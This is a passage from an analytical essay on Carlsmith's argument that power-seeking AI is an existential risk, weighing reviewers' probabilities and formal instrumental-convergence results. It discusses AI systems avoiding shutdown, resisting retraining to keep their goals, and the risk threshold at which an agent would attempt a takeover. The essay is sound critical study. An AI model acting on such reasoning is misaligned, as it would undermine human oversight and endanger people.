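Carlsmith gave the fourth premise a probability of 65% but did not divide it between deployment and damage. To illustrate what happens when a definition makes part of a premise true, suppose that deployment has a probability of 81.25% and that high impact has a probability of 80% given deployment, so that the two multiply to 65%.

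If someone redefines "misaligned" to include high impact, the fourth premise requires only deployment, so its probability rises to 81.25%. The 80% factor moves to the third premise, which now uses the word in its stronger sense, so its probability should fall from 40% to 40% × 80% = 32%.

| Premise | Original definition | Stronger definition, third premise lowered | Stronger definition, third premise left alone |
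|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 32% | 40% |
| 4 | 65% | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5.1% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

In the last column, the reader has raised the probability of the fourth premise because of the new definition but forgotten to lower the probability of the third. This makes the estimated risk a quarter higher, although the reader has no new evidence about AI.

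The same mistake is possible with Carlsmith's actual definitions. Suppose a reader uses "misaligned" for a conflict of goals, as Hadshar does, and gives 50% to the claim that systems without such a conflict are much harder to build, and 80% to the claim that the conflict leads to power-seeking. The reader should then give Carlsmith's third premise 50% × 80% = 40%. If the reader enters 50% instead and copies Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth, the calculation omits the 80% and the total is again 6.4%. A reader who correctly enters 40%, but lowers the fourth premise to 52% because misaligned systems might not seek power, counts the same doubt twice and gets 4.1%.

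Lowering the third premise from 40% to 32% is only an approximation, because that premise is about how hard one kind of system is to build compared with another. The 80% is the probability that deployed systems do a certain amount of damage, and no rule converts it into a change in relative difficulty. The stronger definition makes aligned systems easier to build, but it might also make misaligned systems easier to catch in tests, because a system would have to be more dangerous to count as misaligned. A reader might reasonably lower the third premise to 36% instead, and would then have to put the fourth at about 72% to keep the total at 5.1%.

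Even keeping the total fixed is an approximation. Carlsmith's premises leave out possible futures in which AI systems do $1 trillion of damage even though safe systems were not much harder to build. A change of definition could move a few futures into or out of that group.

### How the reviewers divided their doubt

Open Philanthropy asked people from various fields to review a draft of Carlsmith's report, and twelve agreed to make their reviews public. Most were philosophers or AI researchers. They answered written questions about each part of the argument and gave a rough probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. One of them was the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, whose figures in the table are quick estimates from *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021).

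If the definitions work as described, reviewers who doubt that AI systems would seek power should assign a low probability to the third premise, and those who expect people to prevent serious damage should assign one to the fourth.

| Reviewer | Third premise | Fourth premise | One of the reviewer's main points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 40% | 65% | |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | Correcting failures is fairly easy |
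| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | Doubts the instrumental convergence hypothesis as stated |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | Useful warning shots may never come |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | Humans are not especially power-seeking |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | The report gives too little weight to the number of developers |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | Warning shots deserve a separate premise |
| Soares | 90% | 95% | Society will respond incompetently |
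| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | Somewhat more optimistic about avoiding high-impact failures |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | Wants a more positive argument for instrumental convergence |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | Building APS systems may require understanding their goals |
| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 10% | Warning shots will help people prevent high-impact failures |
| Anonymous 2 | No figure | Over 80% | Hesitant about the definition of APS systems |

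Garfinkel and Thorstad, the two who questioned instrumental convergence most directly, gave the lowest figures for the third premise. Garfinkel called that premise the most important point of disagreement and found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report. He could easily imagine a capable planner with some flawed aims that still rated harmful ways of gaining power very poorly. He therefore placed his doubt in the third premise, as the definitions require.

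Anonymous 1, a software engineer, shows the opposite pattern. This reviewer thought it 80% likely that safe systems would be much harder to build, but only 10% likely that dangerous ones would do $1 trillion of damage, and was optimistic that people would learn from early failures. The doubt here is about how humans would respond, which the definition leaves in the fourth premise.

A low figure for the third premise can reflect doubt that objectives will be flawed, rather than doubt about power-seeking. Wallace gave 30% because he suspected that engineers could not build APS systems without learning a good deal about controlling their goals. He gave the fourth premise 95%, so he evidently thought serious damage was very likely if alignment did turn out to be much harder.

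High estimates are just as ambiguous. Soares explained that alignment did not have to be exceptionally hard for the third premise to be true enough that everyone dies. It only had to be too hard to finish in the time between the first sufficiently capable system and someone's decision to deploy one. He also expected people under pressure to deploy systems that did not look very good. Much of his confidence in the third premise therefore came from his expectations about how developers would behave.

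Levinstein is the least convenient case. He wanted the report to pay more attention to the fact that humans are not especially power-seeking, which seems to count against the step from flawed objectives to power-seeking. Yet he gave the third premise 65%, well above Carlsmith's 40%. He may have thought the point mattered little, or that other considerations outweighed it. He gave only one figure for the whole premise, so we can't tell how likely he thought that step was.

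Garfinkel's review also contains a small real example of a shifting definition. He was unsure what counted as PS-misaligned, since some cases seemed mild, and wrote that he was assuming "some minimum level of seriousness", which Carlsmith's definition does not require. Garfinkel's 15% therefore applies to a stronger claim than Carlsmith's, and might have been higher under the literal definition. He also found it hard to judge the fourth and fifth premises separately, because $1 trillion of damage could mean anything from a financial crash to a pandemic. He would have preferred to skip the fourth and estimate the loss of human power directly. Carlsmith conceded some ambiguity, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without causing any damage.

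Twelve people are too few to show much about which premises readers in general doubt. Eleven gave figures for both premises, and the rank correlation between those figures (on a scale from −1 to 1) is about 0.3, or about 0.9 without Wallace and Anonymous 1. Including or excluding those two reviewers therefore changes whether the two kinds of doubt look largely separate or almost inseparable. Open Philanthropy also did not choose the reviewers at random, and Carlsmith warned that his premises were too imprecise for proper forecasting.

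### The superforecasters

A larger group's answers showed a different pattern. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the report. In September 2022, 21 of them independently answered nearly the same questions. Their median was 50% for the third premise, which one of them left unanswered, and 30% for the fourth. They then discussed the questions with each other and with other superforecasters. By May 2023, the medians were 58% for the third premise and 25% for the fourth.

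They were more confident than Carlsmith that safe systems would be much harder to build, and much less confident that dangerous ones would do great damage. Their median for the fifth premise, the permanent loss of human power, was 5%, compared with his 40%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that they disagreed with him mostly about the premises that come after the definition has settled that the systems seek power.

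Another possible explanation is that forecasters read "misaligned" in its everyday sense and thought that many misaligned systems would never seek power. They would then also give a high figure for the third premise and a low one for the fourth, so the medians can't show which explanation is right. One forecaster gave 100% to the third premise and 0.001% to the fourth, but declined to publish a review, so nobody outside the project can check which reading lay behind the numbers. Finding out where people place their doubt about power-seeking would require a separate survey question about it.

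### Would more premises help, or fewer?

The obvious remedy is to add a seventh premise, that flawed objectives lead to power-seeking, but Soares's main objection to the form of Carlsmith's argument is a reason for caution. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities because they want to seem reasonably uncertain. If they give each of n premises about 50%, the product is 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six premises give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it depended more on the number of steps than on the evidence. Adding a seventh premise at 50% would lower the six-premise result to about 0.8%.

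Soares argued that the probabilities of later steps should often be close to 100%. If the first few steps of a prediction come true, they probably have a common cause, such as widespread incompetence, that also makes the remaining steps more likely. In the same review, he tested his own judgement by dividing one argument into three premises and into six. With three, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. With six, he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, for a total of 69%. He concluded from the drop of eight percentage points that he had not fully escaped the bias himself.

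Adding a premise can still be sound in principle despite the objection. If a reader divides the 40% into 50% for flawed objectives being hard to avoid and 80% for their leading to power-seeking, the total stays at 5.1%. It falls only if the reader adds the 80% and leaves the 40% unchanged. Carlsmith answered Soares that some predictions do require several separate things to happen, and that a good argument divides them where they are actually separate. Where a common cause links several premises, he thought it should become a premise itself. By that standard, there is a good case for making the step from flawed objectives to power-seeking its own premise, since Carlsmith said he would be much less worried if it failed. He also wrote in the appendix to his report that expanding the argument into more premises might be valuable, though he did not attempt it.

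Carlsmith also made a shorter version of the argument with three premises. He gives a 65% chance that it will be possible to build APS systems by 2070, 35% that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20% that deployed PS-misaligned systems will cause an existential catastrophe by disempowering humans. The product is about 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%.

The 35% is lower than the 40% in the longer version because it is no longer conditional on strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith explains that a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive without such incentives. The two figures are consistent if the third premise has a probability of 15% where strong incentives are absent, since 80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%.

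Carlsmith's 20% fits less well. Whenever all six premises are true, the three are also true, so the shorter version should never give a lower probability than the longer one. For the shorter version to reach 5.1%, the 20% would have to be nearly 23%. That gap is small for figures rounded to the nearest five points, and Carlsmith called all his numbers unstable. But the agreement is only weak evidence against Soares's objection, because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

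Shortening the argument does not separate the doubt about power-seeking from the other doubts. It merges deployment, damage and the loss of human power into one step, but the 35% still covers flawed objectives, power-seeking, testing and deception together.

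## Is it a definition, a theorem or a discovery that AI systems will seek power?

The claim that power would be useful to an AI system is close to true by definition. Computer scientists have proved that, in certain simplified settings, keeping options open is the better strategy for most possible goals. Neither point settles whether the systems people build will seek power over humans. That depends on what those systems come to want and what disadvantages seeking power would have for them, and someone would have to discover both.

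### What follows from the word "power"

Carlsmith writes that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, and that "it is so almost by definition". He uses "power" to mean the type of thing that helps many agents pursue many objectives, so the claim that power helps many agents pursue many objectives is true by definition, and no observation could count against it.

The gloss includes the word "almost" because it is about many agents, and any particular agent might be an exception. In *Instrumental Divergence*, which uses decision theory to study the instrumental convergence thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the milk.

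The definition also leaves open which things count as power. Money is power in a modern city but not on a desert island where nobody has anything to sell. Carlsmith lists money, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence, among other things, and says that these are in fact useful for a very wide variety of objectives. Power is useful by his definition, but we need evidence that money and computers are forms of power. That evidence is easy to find, so this part of the argument is well supported.

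If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without any drawbacks, then power is useful to everyone by definition. Gallow points out that birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, if they too come without drawbacks. That is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to dance. What counts as power in this sense also depends on an agent's ends, so there is no reason to assume that an AI system could gain it only at humanity's expense. If "power" instead means having more options, its usefulness is no longer guaranteed, because more options take longer to consider and may make other people resentful.

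### A planner that never considers seeking power

Carlsmith says that instrumental convergence, the step from flawed objectives to power-seeking, is "not a conceptual claim, but rather an empirical claim". To show that the step could fail, he describes an APS version of the electrical grid controller. It plans strategically to send electricity only to one town, and its model of the world represents what it could do with more power, but it never considers plans to seek it. The definitions do not rule out such a system. Carlsmith thinks one might exist in practice, because training will presumably penalise visible power-seeking and could create habits of thought that steer a system away from plans to seek power without fixing its other flaws.

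Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy to achieve. The controller would have to keep overlooking something that would serve its objectives and that it could recognise, which seems to him "a delicate dance". Most people do something similar with murder, which they rarely consider, but he thinks this is because murder seldom serves their objectives. He expects people to consider it much more often where it does, as it might for sociopaths in a violent and lawless place.

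Carlsmith's definitions bring the hypothesis closer to being true by definition. He told Garfinkel that he meant them to pick out planners that could recognise an incentive to gain power and act on it. In his report, he also says he tried to make the definitions support the prediction that such planners will seek power where it would promote their flawed objectives.

If he succeeded completely, a system would count as an agentic planner only if it acted on every useful opportunity it could recognise. An agentic planner with flawed objectives would then, by definition, seek power wherever power would help. The controller that overlooks power would no longer be a counterexample, because it would not count as a planner. But the first two premises would become harder to support, since they would now require that people can build planners this thorough and have strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith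 warns that one could use a weak concept of planning at one point in the argument and a strong one at another, and he says this part of the argument is one of the most likely places for his abstractions to mislead.

Carlsmith also sketches a version that doesn't use the concept of planning. Suppose a system has reliably produced a certain kind of outcome in many complex circumstances, and seeking power would help produce that outcome in a new circumstance. If the system's past behaviour generalises, we should expect it to seek power there. Whether it generalises is a question about training, so it can't be settled by definition. He adds that the case is weaker if developers trained the system to produce those outcomes without visible power-seeking.

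### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential statement of the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. He wrote that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad splits this statement into two claims and adds a third that he thinks the argument for catastrophe requires. The table states all three claims in terms of power.

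| Claim | In plain words | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them. | The meaning of "power", and facts about which resources are useful |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. | Evidence about what such agents want, what else they could do, and what seeking power would cost them |
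| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They are likely to pursue so much of it that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. | Evidence that neither their other values nor their circumstances would make them stop short of this |

Thorstad uses money to illustrate the differences. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to take over the world, partly because they would expect to fail and partly because most find the idea unappealing.

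A simple inequality shows what each claim requires. An agent that weighs up expected gains and losses will try to gain some form of power if

pB − (1 − p)C − H > A.

Here p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, B is the benefit of success, C is the loss from failure, H is how much the agent minds the harm the attempt does to others, and A is the value of the agent's best alternative. Goal Realization establishes only that B is positive. Goal Pursuit requires the whole inequality to hold for some forms of power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires it to hold even when the harm is the disempowerment of humanity.

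Thorstad's robbery example isolates H. He stipulates that he would get away with it, so p is 1 and the consequences of failure don't matter, but he still refuses because of the harm. Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire, although the money would help him, because he would rather spend his time on other things and would probably fail. In his case A is high and p is low. Carlsmith agrees that for most people the returns to starting a billion-dollar company are too low, but observes that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. In that case p is close to 1 and everything that counts against the attempt is close to zero.

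The bank robbery is a good counterexample to the inference that an agent will pursue whatever is useful to it. But the example works only because Thorstad has scruples, so it does not show that AI systems will have them. An agent that was indifferent to the harm and had no better option would rob the bank. Carlsmith's hypothesis is restricted to systems with flawed objectives, but as Garfinkel pointed out in his review, a flaw need not be a lack of scruples. Defending Catastrophic Goal Pursuit therefore requires evidence about how much future systems will mind harming people, as well as evidence that their objectives will be flawed in some way.

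The check is a good example of Goal Pursuit, but picking it up harms nobody, so the example gives little support to the catastrophic version. Carlsmith also replies that human power-seeking is "plenty dangerous" even though ethics, laws and incentives restrain it. He considers the objection that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems will have a different history. He answers that his argument doesn't rely on a comparison with humans, because it starts from the usefulness of power to anything with objectives. He takes more seriously the stronger objection that developers, unlike evolution, can try to produce systems that don't seek power, and might find it fairly easy.

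The choice of alternative, A, matters a good deal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that it makes success more probable, which requires a comparison. Doing nothing cannot be the standard comparison, because it is sometimes the best way to get what you want. Sharadin concludes that, on a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some specific alternative. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is alarming only if AI systems will often have to choose between those two extremes. It would be alarming in general if acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts promoted almost any goal, but it does not. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with $1 as with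 $1 million. He also argues that the thesis is not rescued by another account, on which promoting a goal means making the world fit it better. His examples are strongest for goals that an agent can complete. If an agent wants as much of something as possible, extreme resources may well promote its goal better than moderate ones, so it matters whether training produces goals of that kind.

In an online exchange about his report, Carlsmith later acknowledged that its discussion of instrumental convergence is one of its weakest parts. A critic had accused him of ignoring the costs and benefits an AI system would weigh before trying to take over. The critic withdrew the charge after Carlsmith pointed to passages on controlling a system's options and incentives, such as one about a contractor without access to the company's bank account. But Carlsmith conceded a related weakness. His hypothesis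 is that a system whose behaviour is misaligned on some inputs will also engage in misaligned power-seeking on some inputs, but the danger comes from the inputs the system will actually receive.

In the notation from earlier, the hypothesis is meant to show that M(s, x) is true for at least one physically possible x, so that s is not fully PS-aligned. The third premise requires something stronger, that M(s, x) is true for at least one x that s would receive if deployed. Getting from the first claim to the second requires judging how well people could control a system's objectives, abilities and circumstances, and Carlsmith described his treatment of this as more a catalogue of challenges than a direct argument. He said he knew of no very clean argument for expecting problematic power-seeking from systems that could not take over very easily, but he thought something closer to the classic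 argument applies to systems that could do so very easily and in many different ways.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Informal arguments about robberies and checks depend on which examples come to mind. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) looked for a result that would hold across goals in general. It used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each one. A reward function sets the reward for each state, a number that represents how much the agent wants to be there. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward after discounting. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on.

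Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions that it might have. In the form that Thorstad gives,

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward in state s, V(s) is the total discounted reward of an agent that starts in s and follows an optimal policy, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent already has, because power concerns only what it can still influence. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

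For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room. If it shuts down, it stays in a state called Off forever. If it enters the room, it arrives in a state called Left, and from then on it can stay where it is or move between Left and a state called Right as often as it likes. Suppose also that the reward in each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. From Off, the agent can only collect Off's reward, so Off has a power of 0.5, the average of that reward. From Left, it can spend all its future steps in whichever of the two states has the higher reward, so Left has a power of about 0.67, the average of the higher of two such rewards. If the room had nine states, all connected to each other, each would have a power of 0.9.

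We can work out what the agent would choose by assigning the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three states in every possible way. With γ at 0.9, the first step after the choice carries 10% of the total weight and all later steps together carry 90%. An agent that enters the room spends the first step in Left and the later ones in whichever of the room's two states has the higher reward.

| Off | Left | Right | Weighted average reward in the room | Optimal choice |
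|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.9 | Enter the room |

Entering the room is optimal in four cases out of six because the room contains two of the three places where the highest reward could be. The agent does not value survival in any of these cases.

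Turner and colleagues proved two general theorems of this kind. The first is about power. If one state offers every future that another state offers, once we relabel the states, then at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards give the first state more power as give the second state more. The room meets this condition, because an agent could stay in Left forever just as it could stay in Off forever. The second theorem is about choices. If two actions lead to separate regions, and the first region contains a relabelled copy of the second, then the first action is optimal under at least as many reassignments of the rewards as the second is, whatever the discount rate. Researchers often represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so in their models most reward functions favour avoiding it.

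### The premise that the theorems need

These theorems follow from definitions and logic alone, so no experiment on an AI system could refute them. For the same reason, they can't establish which reward function describes a trained system. Unless training is about equally likely to produce each of the six assignments, the table doesn't support a prediction that a trained system will avoid shutdown. If developers made Off the most rewarding state for 95% of their systems, those systems would choose to shut down, and both theorems would still be true.

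There are two other gaps between the theorems and real systems. In a later version of the paper, Turner and his co-authors note that they assume reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, but not in others. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

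Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorems as an argument for catastrophe. One is that they support the wrong premise. An AI system's resistance to being shut down matters if it is already trying to disempower humanity, but it is not a reason to expect the system to try in the first place. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but Thorstad finds no extended argument for this in the paper. He adds that power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales does better with more of it.

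His next objection is that the results depend on how we describe shutdown. Suppose developers replace Off with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the room has two, and the rewards are again independent and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the highest reward is in Dreamland with a probability of 9/11, or about 82%, so most patient agents would go there. If this works, developers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. If it does not, presumably because an intelligent agent would see that these states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on counting states. The second possibility seems more plausible, and it means that the theorem applies to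 real decisions only if something justifies the way we divide the world into states.

Thorstad's last objection is that counting reassignments of value doesn't show which values a system is likely to learn. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four outcomes, and 18 of them make some crime the most attractive option. But upbringing doesn't assign values at random, so it doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, or that people brought up like him have a 75% chance of becoming criminals. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system with imperfect but decent training could likewise learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, however many worse outcomes were available.

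The old lady example shows that we can't treat the reassignments as equally likely without a reason, but it doesn't show that training will work as well as a good upbringing. Thorstad grants that training can produce goals that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it also came to value the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He replies that more capable systems trained on a wider range of data should make fewer such mistakes, and that no known example comes close to the degree of error that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. Even if everyone accepted the theorems, this disagreement about what training does to a system's goals would remain.

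Turner has since moved away from the original framing and has described the focus on optimal policies as misleading for alignment work. He prefers a later paper, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, in which they begin by acknowledging that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. It covers a range of ways of making decisions, including random choice and learning from experience. Its key concept is retargetability, which means, roughly, that changing a setting can redirect the same decision-making process from one outcome to another. Turner and Tadepalli show that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power across most settings. This removes one of the gaps, because the result no longer depends on perfect optimisation. But it is still a claim about most settings, and developers choose theirs to get particular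 behaviour, so predicting what a trained system will do still requires a premise about which settings training tends to reach.

### If an AI system's desires were random

Gallow asks what would follow if the desires of a superintelligent agent called Sia were like a random draw from all possible desires. He has reservations about this assumption, since training Sia for a task might make her more likely to want to do it. But he accepts it for the sake of argument, to see whether instrumental convergence would then support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He assumes that we have no reason to expect Sia to prefer any outcome to any other, and that knowing how much she wants one outcome would not help us predict how much she wants the others.

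In a single decision between two actions with different expected consequences, Sia, whose desires are random, is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. So if she can either seize power or leave people alone, and no further choices follow, we have no more reason to expect her to seize power than to leave people alone. If she has n actions to choose from, and outcomes are described in enough detail to include what she did, she chooses any given action with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three actions.

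Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance, assuming that the strengths of Sia's desires follow a normal distribution. If an action leads to various outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, he measures how little it leaves to chance by

√(p₁² + p₂² + …).

The standard deviation of how much Sia will like an action is 1 if the outcome is certain and about 0.71 if the action amounts to a coin toss between two outcomes, because good and bad results partly cancel out. The certain outcome is therefore more likely to be her favourite, and also more likely to be her least favourite. If she can choose between one action with a certain outcome and two that each amount to a coin toss between different outcomes, she has about a 37% chance of choosing the certain one and about a 32% chance of choosing each of the others. But this bias does not clearly favour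 power. Improving her own intelligence, for instance, might leave more to chance, because she could not predict what she would choose afterwards.

The second bias is towards actions that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one. If she knows in advance what they are, she takes the first only if she likes it best, so the probability that she waits on the first day is 90%. This is essentially what happened with the room and the Off state, so Gallow's model confirms part of what Turner and colleagues found.

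A preference for more choices can nevertheless lead to reckless behaviour. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. The same bias could favour keeping humans around, since other agents tend to create decisions she would not otherwise face.

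The third bias is towards keeping her current desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose freely between two prizes, or change them so that she will certainly choose the first prize. Even if she also cares whether she changed her desires, keeping them lets her choose between two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one. If we treat all three outcomes as equally likely to be her favourite, the probability that she keeps her desires is 2/3. This supports including goal preservation on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, and the bias could make her resist people who want to retrain her.

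Even where a bias exists, it may be small. Gallow notes that people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say either. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but at best weakly supports the idea that catastrophe is the default. He also concludes that learning more requires empirical work on the goals of future AI systems. His results weaken only the part of the case that relies on ignorance of an AI system's goals, so they would not rebut positive evidence that training produces power-seeking systems.

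### Can we rank options by power without knowing an agent's goals?

A prediction that an agent will choose the more powerful position is useful only if we can tell which position that is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares positions by the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about from each. A surgeon who can offer an operation or a drug has more power in this sense than a doctor who can offer only the drug. Tarsney then considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utility function is drawn at random, with no bias towards any outcome. He proves results about how such an agent would choose between two positions under four definitions of "more power".

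| The first position gives more power if it… | How the random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| allows everything the second allows, and something else as well | More likely to choose the first than the second |
| expands what the second allows in every direction | Chooses the first with probability 1 |
| allows everything the second would allow if we relabelled the outcomes, and something else as well | At least as likely to choose the first |
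| expands a relabelled version of the second in every direction | More likely to choose the first than the second |

Gallow complains that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial. Tarsney replies that his own results are elementary but not empty. Under the second definition, the agent will accept at least a small risk to reach the more powerful position, which is a prediction about behaviour. The first two results also explain why many agents would want to survive and to acquire information. A surviving agent can usually still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, and an agent that receives free information can always ignore it.

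Real choices seldom fit these definitions, because taking one path usually closes off something that another would leave open. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can avoid this problem if it must rank every pair of positions and predict choices without any information about goals. His proof uses two positions, which can be illustrated with ten outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, and the other nine each have a probability of 1/12.

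| | Can eliminate one outcome | Can make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The numbers are the best expected utilities that each agent can achieve. The first agent is easy to please, so it wants the power to avoid the one bad outcome, while the second is hard to please and wants the power to pursue the one good outcome. Unless we know which type an agent is, we cannot say which position is more powerful in a sense that predicts its choice. Instrumental convergence therefore holds in part, but for pairs like this we cannot use it to predict what an agent will choose.

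An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without disempowering anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever any one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and refuse to give way, but leaves to future work the question of when seeking power means disempowering others.

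The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose such an agent values its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and expects u from cooperating with humans. If a successful takeover would bring its best outcome and a failed one its worst, it should attempt a takeover whenever the risk of failure is below 1 − u. An agent that expects 0.4 from cooperating would accept a risk of up to 60%, while one that expects 0.95 would accept up to 5%.

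Tarsney contrasts this with a future in which many powerful agents keep each other in check, as people do now. Pursuing power in that future is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. He thinks instrumental convergence may then be of little help in predicting what AI systems will do. This agrees with Carlsmith's later view that the argument is strongest for systems that could take over very easily.

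The ease of a takeover therefore affects both the third and fifth premises of the six-premise argument. It affects the fifth, that power-seeking will grow until humanity loses power, because an easier takeover is more likely to succeed. It affects the third because a system is harder to make practically PS-aligned if it would find a takeover attempt worthwhile on the inputs it receives. Someone who becomes more confident that a takeover would be easy should raise their probability for both premises.

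## Do "agent", "goal" and "misaligned" keep one meaning throughout the argument?

"Agent", "goal" and "misaligned" can each keep one meaning throughout Carlsmith's full version of the argument if the reader keeps to his definitions. But each word has a weak sense and a strong sense, and some steps are easier to defend in the weak sense and others in the strong sense. Anyone who picks whichever sense is convenient at each step is equivocating.

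The word "power" shows how a change in meaning differs from a premise that is true by definition. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) separates several meanings of the word. In one, power is being well placed to reach a goal whatever happens. If two people's bus to the airport breaks down, the one with money for a taxi has more power. In another, power is control over resources that matter to humanity, such as all the iron on earth or other people's decisions.

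| Meaning of "power" | AI systems with distant goals will seek power | An AI system with enough power would control humanity's future |
|---|---|---|
| Being well placed to reach a goal | Plausible | Doubtful |
| Control over resources that matter to humanity | Doubtful | Nearly true by definition |

Each claim is plausible in one of the two senses, but neither sense makes both plausible, so an argument that combines them equivocates. The bottom right cell has a different fault because it gives no information about AI. Levinstein and Rushing expect AI systems with goals to seek power in the taxi-money sense, but are largely agnostic about whether these systems would seek control. They give a 25% probability that an advanced system will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

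### How much planning makes an agent?

Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning is permissive in most respects. A planner can have short-term objectives, plan only in some circumstances, and be able only to answer questions. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves, qualifies. The one demanding requirement is that what the system does must resemble human planning, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco, closely enough to justify similar predictions about its behaviour.

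The most important prediction is that a planner with flawed objectives will seek power where it recognises that power would help. Carlsmith tried to build "something like the validity of such predictions" into his definitions, but warned that people may confuse weaker concepts of planning with stronger ones.

In one of Carlsmith's own examples, a company automates its chief executive's long-term planning with four programs. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that should do well, a third predicts whether human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. No single program is trying to maximise earnings, but Carlsmith counts the combination as an agentic planner with strategic awareness. Companies might well pay for such a system, which supports the second premise. Whether the system would seek power in unintended ways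 is much less clear, since one program is meant to reject illegal plans. Someone changes the meaning of "agent" if they think of this system when judging what companies will build, but of a single-minded schemer when judging what agents do.

Some invented probabilities show what the change can do.

| Sense of "agent" | The most useful AI systems will be agents | Agents with flawed objectives will seek power | Product |
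|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 40% | 36% |
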